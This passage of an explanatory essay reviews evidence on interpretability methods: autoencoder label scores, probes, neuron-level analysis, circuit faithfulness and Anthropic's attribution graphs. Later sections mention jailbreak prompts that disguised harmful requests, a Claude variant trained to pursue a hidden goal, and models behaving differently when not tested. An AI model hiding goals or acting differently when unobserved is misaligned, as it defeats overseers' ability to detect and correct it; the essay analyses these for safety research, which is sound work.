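The first is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and two colleagues at the University of Bristol (2025). They applied the kind of null model described earlier, a network with random parameters, to sparse autoencoders on open-weight Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the normal version, on the model as it was before training, and on two versions with the trained parameters replaced by random numbers of similar size, one of which kept the trained word representations. They also included a control in which every token entered the model as fresh random noise, so a repeated word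 was represented differently each time.

The researchers then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then graded the labels by judging whether they fit the marked tokens in a set of passages. The score was the probability that a true match would rank above a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. The noise control scored near 0.5.

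As with the invented French feature, some differences between words survive processing by a model with random weights. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a single word in such a model, and a label such as "the word Tuesday" will be accurate. But the label is uninteresting, because it describes the input and not anything the model learned to do with it. Heap and colleagues found a hint of this in their data. Features in later layers fired on a wider range of words in the trained models, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, but not in the random models.

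Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023 on its one-layer model, and there the scores did differ between the trained model and the random one. The Bristol results agree for small models. Random versions of the smallest Pythia scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic had tested its method properly, but its reassuring result didn't carry over to the larger models people care about. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models; their criticism is limited to the average score. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a harsher result by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that baselines made of random features could do about as well as trained autoencoders on interpretability, classification and editing the model's behaviour.

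The second study, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), examines the test questions. It covers 1,001 grading runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. The runs are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In each run, a language model sees a label and a set of short passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens match the label. For passages on which the feature fires, the software cuts out 17 tokens around the one where the feature is most active, so in 91 per cent of these passages the peak is on the ninth token. The ninth token is almost always marked in these passages and almost never marked in those on which the feature does not fire.

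Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read the labels. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens the software marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If the marks in the non-firing passages were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, still higher on average, but it would outscore the language model in only slightly more than half of the runs. A second rule, which only counts marks and depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

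A grader can pass the standard test without reading the label, which makes it a bad test of labels but doesn't mean that the labels are bad. Chen found only 16 passages per grader in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and the language models rarely followed it on those passages. The study also didn't show that the flaw changes which features score highest. On passages cut from ordinary text at random places, one commercial grader's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations of 49 features. When Chen shuffled the labels, the correlation fell to 0.013, so the labels did contain information, but the standard score was a poor measure of how much. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label and the score for shuffled labels, which would take little extra work.

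Chiaburu and colleagues found a related problem with autoencoders for image models. They adapted the automatic score to images, checked it in a study with human participants, and compared it with other common measures of interpretability. Those measures correlated neither with the automatic score nor with each other. A company that reports a single interpretability figure for its features has therefore chosen one measure, and another might have ranked the same features differently.

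### Whether the features are useful

Researchers can also test features without relying on their labels, by checking whether the features help with a task. If an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from its features should do well, especially when there are few training examples.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence was grammatical. Most of the results are for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. They trained some probes on the raw activations and others on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes.

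Trying many methods and reporting only the best result can easily make a new method look better than it is, so the researchers imitated what a practitioner would do. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on held-out test data. They did this with five ordinary methods, and again with autoencoder probes added. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it slightly lowered overall performance. Adding it gave no average improvement when the researchers cut the number of examples or made one class rare. For mislabelled training data, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary probe, and the autoencoder probe did no better.

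Detection was worse when the test text differed from the training text. One feature, labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, scoring 0.99 on the scale Heap and colleagues used. On French translations of those sentences, its score dropped to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Reading the English passages on which the feature fires would not reveal this failure of recall, which is the opposite of how the multilingual coffee feature in Llama behaves. Labels also misled in the other direction, since a feature that detected Italian subjects very well had a label about the names of researchers.

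Anthropic reported in October 2024 that classifiers built from autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues could not replicate this. They did not have the single dataset Anthropic had used, and in their own collection the autoencoder classifiers outperformed ordinary ones on only 2.2 per cent of datasets. Anthropic had also combined information from all the tokens in a passage, not only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, that share rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they built a better ordinary classifier that also used all the tokens, so most of the apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

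This was only partly an outside correction, because the lead researchers were at MIT but the senior author was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which had published its own large set of autoencoders. In March 2025 his team there also reported negative results. Ordinary probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than autoencoders did, so the team gave a lower priority to autoencoder research, in which it had invested heavily.

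Another test checks which features have a real connection to a task. A researcher who searches 32,000 features for ones that track the sentiment of film reviews will find some that do so by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method called *knockoffs*. The method creates a fake version of each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the sentiment. The researcher then trains a classifier on the real and fake features together. A real feature that gets a much larger weight than its fake is probably connected to the sentiment. The number of fakes that outweigh their originals by the same margin gives a rough estimate of how many real features passed the test by luck.

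Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of the smallest Pythia model and ran the test on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He set the threshold so that on average no more than a tenth of the selected features would be false discoveries. The method selected 129, about a quarter. Enkhbayar calls the rest noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature that tracks mentions of Tuesday should fail a test about film reviews even if it tracks them well. The threshold also doesn't limit how many real connections the test misses. And the limit on false discoveries assumes that activations follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for features that are zero most of the time. The study does support the view that a highly active feature's apparent relevance to a question is weak evidence of a real connection.

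Defenders of autoencoders still have a good argument, which Kantamneni and colleagues partly accept. A probe tests for a property someone has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder produces thousands of candidate properties. While inspecting features, the researchers noticed that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong answers. Three language models, by majority vote, later judged a quarter of a sample of those answers to be wrong. The researchers also noticed that in a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop. They could also find both problems with ordinary probes, but only after inspecting the features had led them to look. Features may therefore be useful as a source of hypotheses, as long as someone tests them, because a wrong label then wastes only one experiment.

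### Back to neurons

The most surprising correction is to the premise that led companies to build autoencoders, that individual neurons are too muddled to interpret. Two results from 2023 supported this premise. Anthropic rated the neurons of its one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0. A project at OpenAI judged about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

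Doubts about the premise came first from outside the large companies. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, found a circuit in an early image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. This helped persuade the field that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now believes that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence.

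He attributes much of the muddle in the early image model to flaws in its design. When he retrained it with ordinary improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7 per cent have two related functions. An apparently arbitrary mixture is often a chain of associations. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". He stresses that the percentages are preliminary and depend on the threshold for counting weak activations.

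*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more exact results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

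The 95 per cent figure sounds better than it would be in practice. Suppose the judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires on one passage in a hundred. In 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, but will also pick out 495 of the other 9,900. Only 16 per cent of its predictions that the neuron fires will be correct. Random text also makes the test easier, because it is simpler to tell text about coffee from arbitrary web pages than from text about coffins.

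Anthropic contributed to the revision in November with Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but an automatic description of its firings does not mention John. The neuron responds to a strange mixture of inputs, yet its effect on the output is simple. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. In a companion piece, they found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

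This is close to the effect-based label Ronge and colleagues had asked for. It doesn't show that the old labels were right, and the claim is narrower than "this neuron means John". A neuron that reliably adds "John" when it fires may still not fire most of the time when the model is about to write "John", so its recall is unknown.

Goodfire has a stake in its interpretability claims. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the two companies' talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Outside scrutiny came within days of the technical paper, when testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked what text Goodfire had used. They suggested trying gibberish, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and malicious prompts meant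 to get around a model's safeguards. The suggestion is fair, since a safety team would most want to rely on a label in those cases.

Goodfire had measured how few neurons a model needs, but only in one model. Two weeks later a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group allowed each model the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and counted the neurons it had to keep on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which supports Goodfire. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons overall. Anyone who wants to follow how that model handled one token has to account for all 286,000.

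The group also found that Goodfire had left one part of the Qwen model out of the count. With that part included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent, although a better way of choosing them lowers the figure to 12 per cent. These findings don't test Cammarata's estimate that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job. The group says its next step is a labelling study to test that estimate.

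## Do circuits explain the whole behaviour

Even if every feature in the Dallas graph had an accurate label, the graph could leave out most of what Claude does to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". A circuit claim describes how parts work together and implies that the parts outside the circuit hardly matter for the behaviour. Researchers test this by *ablation*, which means overwriting some of the model's activations with values that carry little or no information about the task and seeing how the output changes.

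### Two tests of a circuit

If a text breaks off after "Mary and John sat down in the café, and John handed the menu to", the next word should be "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers can score the model by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" and averaging over many similar sentences. A score of 0 means the model has no preference between the names on average. Each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of the right name by about 2.7.

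Let F(M) be the full model's score, F(C) the score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and F(∅) the score when they ablate everything. Then

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit alone scores 3.3, and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 80 per cent. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores excludes the part the model would get even with everything ablated.

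An 80 per cent score shows that the circuit can do most of the task alone. The full model may have other ways of doing it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore proposed a test of completeness. For any set K of parts in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar scores. The gap is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

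and it should be small whichever K the tester picks.

In the invented example, K is the set of parts that write the name into the output. Without K, the circuit falls to 0.6, almost as low as the model with everything ablated, while the full model falls only to 2.5. That gap of 1.9 is more than half of the 3.5 points between a working model and a fully ablated one. Something outside the circuit can write the name when K is missing, and the researchers could not see this from the faithfulness score because K was working when they measured it. The same test would show that a circuit for recognising French by its accents is incomplete if the model can also recognise French by its common words.

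### The names circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, the parts that copy information from one token to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

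The full model scored 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit alone scored 0.46 less, or 87 per cent of the full score. This figure is not quite the faithfulness defined above, because the researchers divided by the full score without subtracting a baseline. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the activations of the other heads with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, so those heads still signalled that a name should come next, but not which name.

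Then they switched off all the name movers in the model, and the score dropped by only 5 per cent because other heads, which did not normally do this job, had taken over. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and tested its completeness. The gaps were small when they chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads with the same function. When they built K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly the full model's score. A circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so passing the test on a few of them is weak evidence.

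A cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model. It was the better circuit by faithfulness alone, but removing random sets of parts was enough to show that it was incomplete.

An incomplete circuit can still support a correct prediction. If GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause errors. When the team added a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that they left out of it the model's other main component, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, without which GPT-2 cannot do the task.

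Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed their own completeness test, but it was outside researchers who showed how much the 87 per cent figure depended on how they measured it.

### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices a tester must make in an ablation, including whether to ablate whole parts or only the connections between them, what to replace the original activations with, and whether to ablate at every token or only at particular ones. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

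Miller and colleagues then retested the names circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the tokens the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every token. Depending on the method, the same circuit could score above 100 per cent or below zero.

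The result even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 3 out of 4.5, or 67 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher figures for their circuit. Percentages for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. Although the circuit matched the model on average, it failed to do so on many individual sentences.

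These results don't show that the names circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. If a tester sets activations to zero, the circuit has to include whatever leads the model to predict a name next. If the tester replaces them with their averages over similar sentences, the information that a name comes next remains, and the circuit only has to explain the choice of name.

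Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the kind of ablation used. They tested tiny models whose parameters encode a program that people wrote, so the correct circuit is known. One model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. In an earlier comparison, three automatic circuit-finding methods scored imperfectly because they left such connections out. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods by the kind of ablation the methods used, all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the ablation.

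Other researchers have tried to make the tests more formal. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shi and colleagues wrote statistical-style criteria for circuit hypotheses and applied them to artificial circuits and to circuits discovered in language models. The criteria cover whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has parts it doesn't need.

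Changing the wording of the sentences can matter as much as changing the ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 on several versions of the names task. The circuit from plain two-person sentences had a faithfulness of −0.62 on sentences with three people. But it scored only 0.07 on the two-person sentences it came from, and a circuit from sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on them. The method had already failed on the original wording, so these figures are stronger evidence against that method than against circuits built and checked by hand.

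### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Unlike the names circuit, an attribution graph describes one prompt instead of a whole task, and its parts are features instead of attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic explained the method in March 2025, mostly using an 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model. Anthropic instead trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which takes the input to each layer of neurons and predicts the output, using a few features at a time. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. When the transcoder replaced the neurons throughout the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was hard because the team had excluded prompts on which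 the model was wrong or very confident. Even so, a replacement whose top prediction differs from the original model's half the time is a poor guide to that model.

For a given prompt, the researchers measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at every layer and token, and add each difference back as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The stand-in then gives exactly the same answer as the model. This isn't evidence that it works in the same way, because the match would be just as exact if the transcoder had learned nothing and the error nodes supplied everything.

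**Influence.** The useful question is how much of the answer comes through features. The strength of the connection between two features is the activation of the first multiplied by a fixed weight, and the input to any feature is the sum of its incoming connections. The researchers ignore the signs of these strengths and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence along paths of every length is

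A + A² + A³ + …

They calculate two scores from this. The *replacement score* is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through features and avoids error nodes. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error node. One example graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

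The name "completeness score" is unfortunate because Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a different test. They remove parts of the real model and compare what happens, while Anthropic calculates its score inside the stand-in without removing anything. A graph could score 0.80 and still miss a backup route that only becomes active when the main one fails.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes. For a prompt about an invented organisation's acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and 27 nodes scored 0.58. The diagrams in the papers are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". Leaving these out is a sensible way to explain a finding,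 but without scores, nobody has measured how much of the behaviour the best-known diagrams account for.

Finally, the researchers ran perturbation tests, changing features in the real model and checking whether the effects matched the graph. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the graph's prediction. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly. This is good evidence that the graphs are informative.

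A broader test went less well. The team made the same change to the stand-in and to the research model and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the discrepancies grew substantially with each further layer. This test resembles the completeness test because it checks whether the explanation and the model still behave alike after someone interferes with both.

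The steering experiments on individual prompts look better partly because the researchers had more freedom to choose the settings. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero was not enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, as one would expect if other parts of the model do the same job.

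### What Anthropic says the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs were informative for about a quarter of prompts, and that even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The company's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), makes the same point and adds that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

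Some omissions follow from the method. It freezes the attention patterns, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. For example, when Claude was asked what year the Second World War ended and given three options, it correctly chose option B. The graph traced this to a feature that marked B as the correct answer, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where a feature matters because it stayed off.

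Error nodes can dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing software, disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what triggered the refusal. They point out that the transcoder is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data, which is the kind of text attackers write.

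The most instructive case is a trick that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of an innocent phrase. Claude started to comply, then began its next sentence with "However" and refused. According to the graph, features for the start of a new sentence helped cause the change. When Lindsey and colleagues switched those features off while holding the attention patterns fixed, as the graph assumes, Claude mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns respond, as they would in ordinary use, Claude kept complying instead. They reported both results and concluded that their graphs were missing the key mechanism.

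### Rebuilding the method on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat any of this on Claude, but they can build the same tools for models whose parameters are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that participants in the company's fellowship programme developed with Decode Research. The library computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser, and lets users change features to check the result. The website Neuronpedia, which also stores feature labels, hosts a version that needs no installation.

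The non-profit research group EleutherAI wrote its own library, Attribute, and Goodfire built a third implementation for its own use. Researchers from all these groups and Google DeepMind then jointly reviewed the results. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the reimplementations reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the prompt about Dallas activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, alongside shortcuts that ran straight from Dallas to Austin, much as in Claude. By the time of the review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

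This replicates the method with new code and new models. It is indirect evidence about Claude, and it is only partly independent because the review's first two authors also led Anthropic's original work. They nonetheless reported that in many cases error nodes were too common for anyone to trace the important steps.

The review also describes a more basic problem. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral-like curve, and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show "lookup table" features, each covering certain combinations of inputs. The transcoder may reproduce the model's answers while breaking a smooth structure into fragments, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not keeping the geometry intact. Each graph also covers only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so researchers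 have to compare many graphs to learn how the model adds in general.

Goodfire found a similar disagreement about GPT-2. Earlier researchers had published a circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire's graph differed somewhat, showing many narrow rules of thumb, including a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Both accounts may be partly right, and Goodfire suspects that transcoder training favours narrow features.

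In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automated the grouping of features and the labelling of those groups, which people normally do by hand. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, their software sorted 458 features into eight groups. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a graph that a person made from 21 features.

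They also extended Anthropic's Texas-to-California swap to every ordered pair of American states, suppressing the features for the first state, amplifying those for the second, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. It did so in 72.8 per cent of the 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent when they used random features matched for number and layer, and 4.2 per cent when they used the most influential features in the graph regardless of label. They let the attention patterns change in response, which makes the test harder to pass than if the patterns were frozen.

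These controls, which the average label scores that random networks could match had lacked, give solid support to the claim that the labelled groups affect the answer. The 72.8 per cent is a best case, because for each pair the researchers tried several combinations of groups and, where necessary, several strengths. The controls got a similar search over strengths. Success also varied by subject, falling to 18.9 per cent when the task was to name the painter of a picture. A swap shows that certain features are enough to redirect an answer, but it doesn't show how many other routes the model uses when nobody is steering it.

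### Small changes that reshuffle the features

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026), at Columbia University, found a flaw in how attribution graphs predict the effect of changing one feature. The autoencoders Li studied keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token, 16 out of 32,768 in the main example. An attribution graph assumes that the same features stay selected after an intervention.

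Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The graph predicts that the second feature will drop from 3.0 to 2.8. In fact, it is no longer selected and falls to zero, while the third feature rises from zero to 2.9. These numbers are invented, but on the public autoencoders Li tested, removing a single feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

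Li scaled the error so that 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 means no better than predicting no change. In the main example, the standard graph's median error was 0.739. Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, applies the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selects features again. Its median error was 0.121.

But when Li used the two graphs to predict the model's output on a task that involved matching verbs to their subjects, the margin graph did worse. The sudden appearance and disappearance of features implied a bigger change than the model underwent. Part of the reshuffling therefore comes from the autoencoder, not the model, and a graph can be accurate about the features but less accurate about the behaviour, which is what people usually want to explain.

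Li's numbers come from small Pythia models and measure changes from one layer to the next. Anthropic's transcoder gives each feature its own threshold, so features don't compete for a fixed number of places, although a feature's activation can still jump when it crosses its threshold. In autoencoders without such jumps, features switching on or off accounted for only 5 per cent of the change. The error for Claude's graphs could be much smaller than 0.739, but nobody outside Anthropic can measure it. For a single intervention, checkers can avoid the problem by rerunning the model, which was also faster than the margin graph in Li's timings.

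The work doesn't need a large laboratory. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Many checks need no training, because others have already published the transcoders.

### What a failed completeness test means for safety

An incomplete circuit can still support some claims. If replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changes its answer to "Sacramento", the model was using something like a Texas step on that prompt, whatever else it was doing. Defenders of the names circuit can argue that the backup heads are irrelevant to how GPT-2 normally works, since they take over only when someone disables the name movers. On that view, the circuit is a reasonable guide to the intact model, even though the failed completeness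 test shows that it is a poor guide to a damaged one.

Safety teams often want to change the model, though. Suppose the behaviour in the invented example were harmful, and a company switched off K to remove it. Judging by the circuit alone, the company would expect the score to fall to 0.6, which leaves odds of less than 2 to 1 in favour of the harmful answer. The full model's score would be 2.5, which leaves odds of about 12 to 1, so most of the behaviour would remain even though the company had removed the part it understood.

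Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal. One symptom was that the model added an unwanted extra verse to the end of a poem. Suppressing the features linked to the goal cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent, so the circuit was important but not the whole cause. Another symptom was that the model recommended chocolate for soup. The strongest routes to that answer did not pass through the goal features, but suppressing those features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

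A company can reply that it would test the model after the change and notice if the behaviour remained. That is right for extra verses and chocolate, but testing works less well for behaviour that appears only when the model detects no sign of a test. Finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons for looking inside a model.

Completeness matters even more when a company finds no problem. The absence of deception from an attribution graph is evidence that the model is not being deceptive only if the graph would have included the deception. Lindsey and colleagues say that, in a formal safety argument, using their methods and finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. A company that now bases a stronger safety claim on an attribution graph should have to show what has improved since 2025.

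An evaluation of whether a circuit explains the whole behaviour could include its ablation method, the spread of scores across individual prompts, and the largest gap between the circuit and the full model found by searching for a set of components, K, to remove from both. The search has to try to make the circuit fail, since the names circuit passed when its discoverers chose K at random and failed when they looked for a K that would expose a gap. Anyone with enough patience can do that search on an open-weight model, but an outsider needs Anthropic's permission to do it on Claude.

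## When outsiders must test the claim on a different model

Few outsiders get permission to test the claim on the company's own model. Most test it on an open-weight model instead, and then have to work out what the result means for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

As with the invented French feature, a success on a substitute model is usually stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Claude has some ability. If Claude has it, there is a 40 per cent chance that Llama has it too. If Claude lacks it, the chance is 5 per cent. The outsider's experiment finds the ability 60 per cent of the time when Llama has it, and never when Llama doesn't. A positive result is then eight times as likely if Claude has the ability, so it raises the estimate from 50 to 89 per cent. A negative result lowers it only to 44 per cent, because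 Llama may lack the ability even if Claude has it, or the experiment may have missed it in Llama.

A failed replication counts for more against a general claim. If a company says that all large chat models have the ability, its claim covers Llama. Suppose that Llama certainly has the ability if the general claim is true, and has a 20 per cent chance of having it if the claim is false. The same negative result now lowers the estimated probability that the claim is true from 50 to 31 per cent. If the experiment were good enough to find the ability 95 per cent of the time when it is present, the estimate would fall to about 6 per cent. How much a failed replication weakens a claim therefore depends on the claim's wording and the quality of the experiment. Two of Anthropic's recent claims show how hard it can be to judge the wording and the experiment.

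### Detecting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether Claude can accurately describe its own activations. He set four criteria for introspection. The description must be *accurate*. It must be *grounded*, meaning that it would change if the internal state were different. The link between the state and the description must be *internal*, so the model can't infer the state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must have a *metacognitive representation* of the state, such as a representation that an unusual thought is present, and not only turn the state into words.

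To test this, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt, which left a pattern for "all caps". He told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, apparently about loudness or shouting. Steering a model towards "bread" can make it say "bread" without any introspection, so Lindsey first asked whether there was a thought at all. The model also has to answer before the injection changes its visible output, because otherwise it could read the concept from that output.

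Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

An independent researcher then tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight Llama. They tested two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt, running each combination 20 times. To succeed, Llama had to immediately report an injection and name the concept, and stay coherent. It succeeded in 0 of 400 trials and raised no false alarms in 80 controls. At low strengths, Llama wrote normally but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the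 concept in the middle of nonsense, such as a long string of "caps caps caps". The researcher looked for a strength in between that would work and found none.

They tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also listed reasons the result might be wrong. They had stored Llama's parameters at reduced precision to fit the model on rented chips, which could have disturbed its activations. Their injection software probably differed from Anthropic's, and they had tested only two concepts. Llama might also have formed a signal that it did not report.

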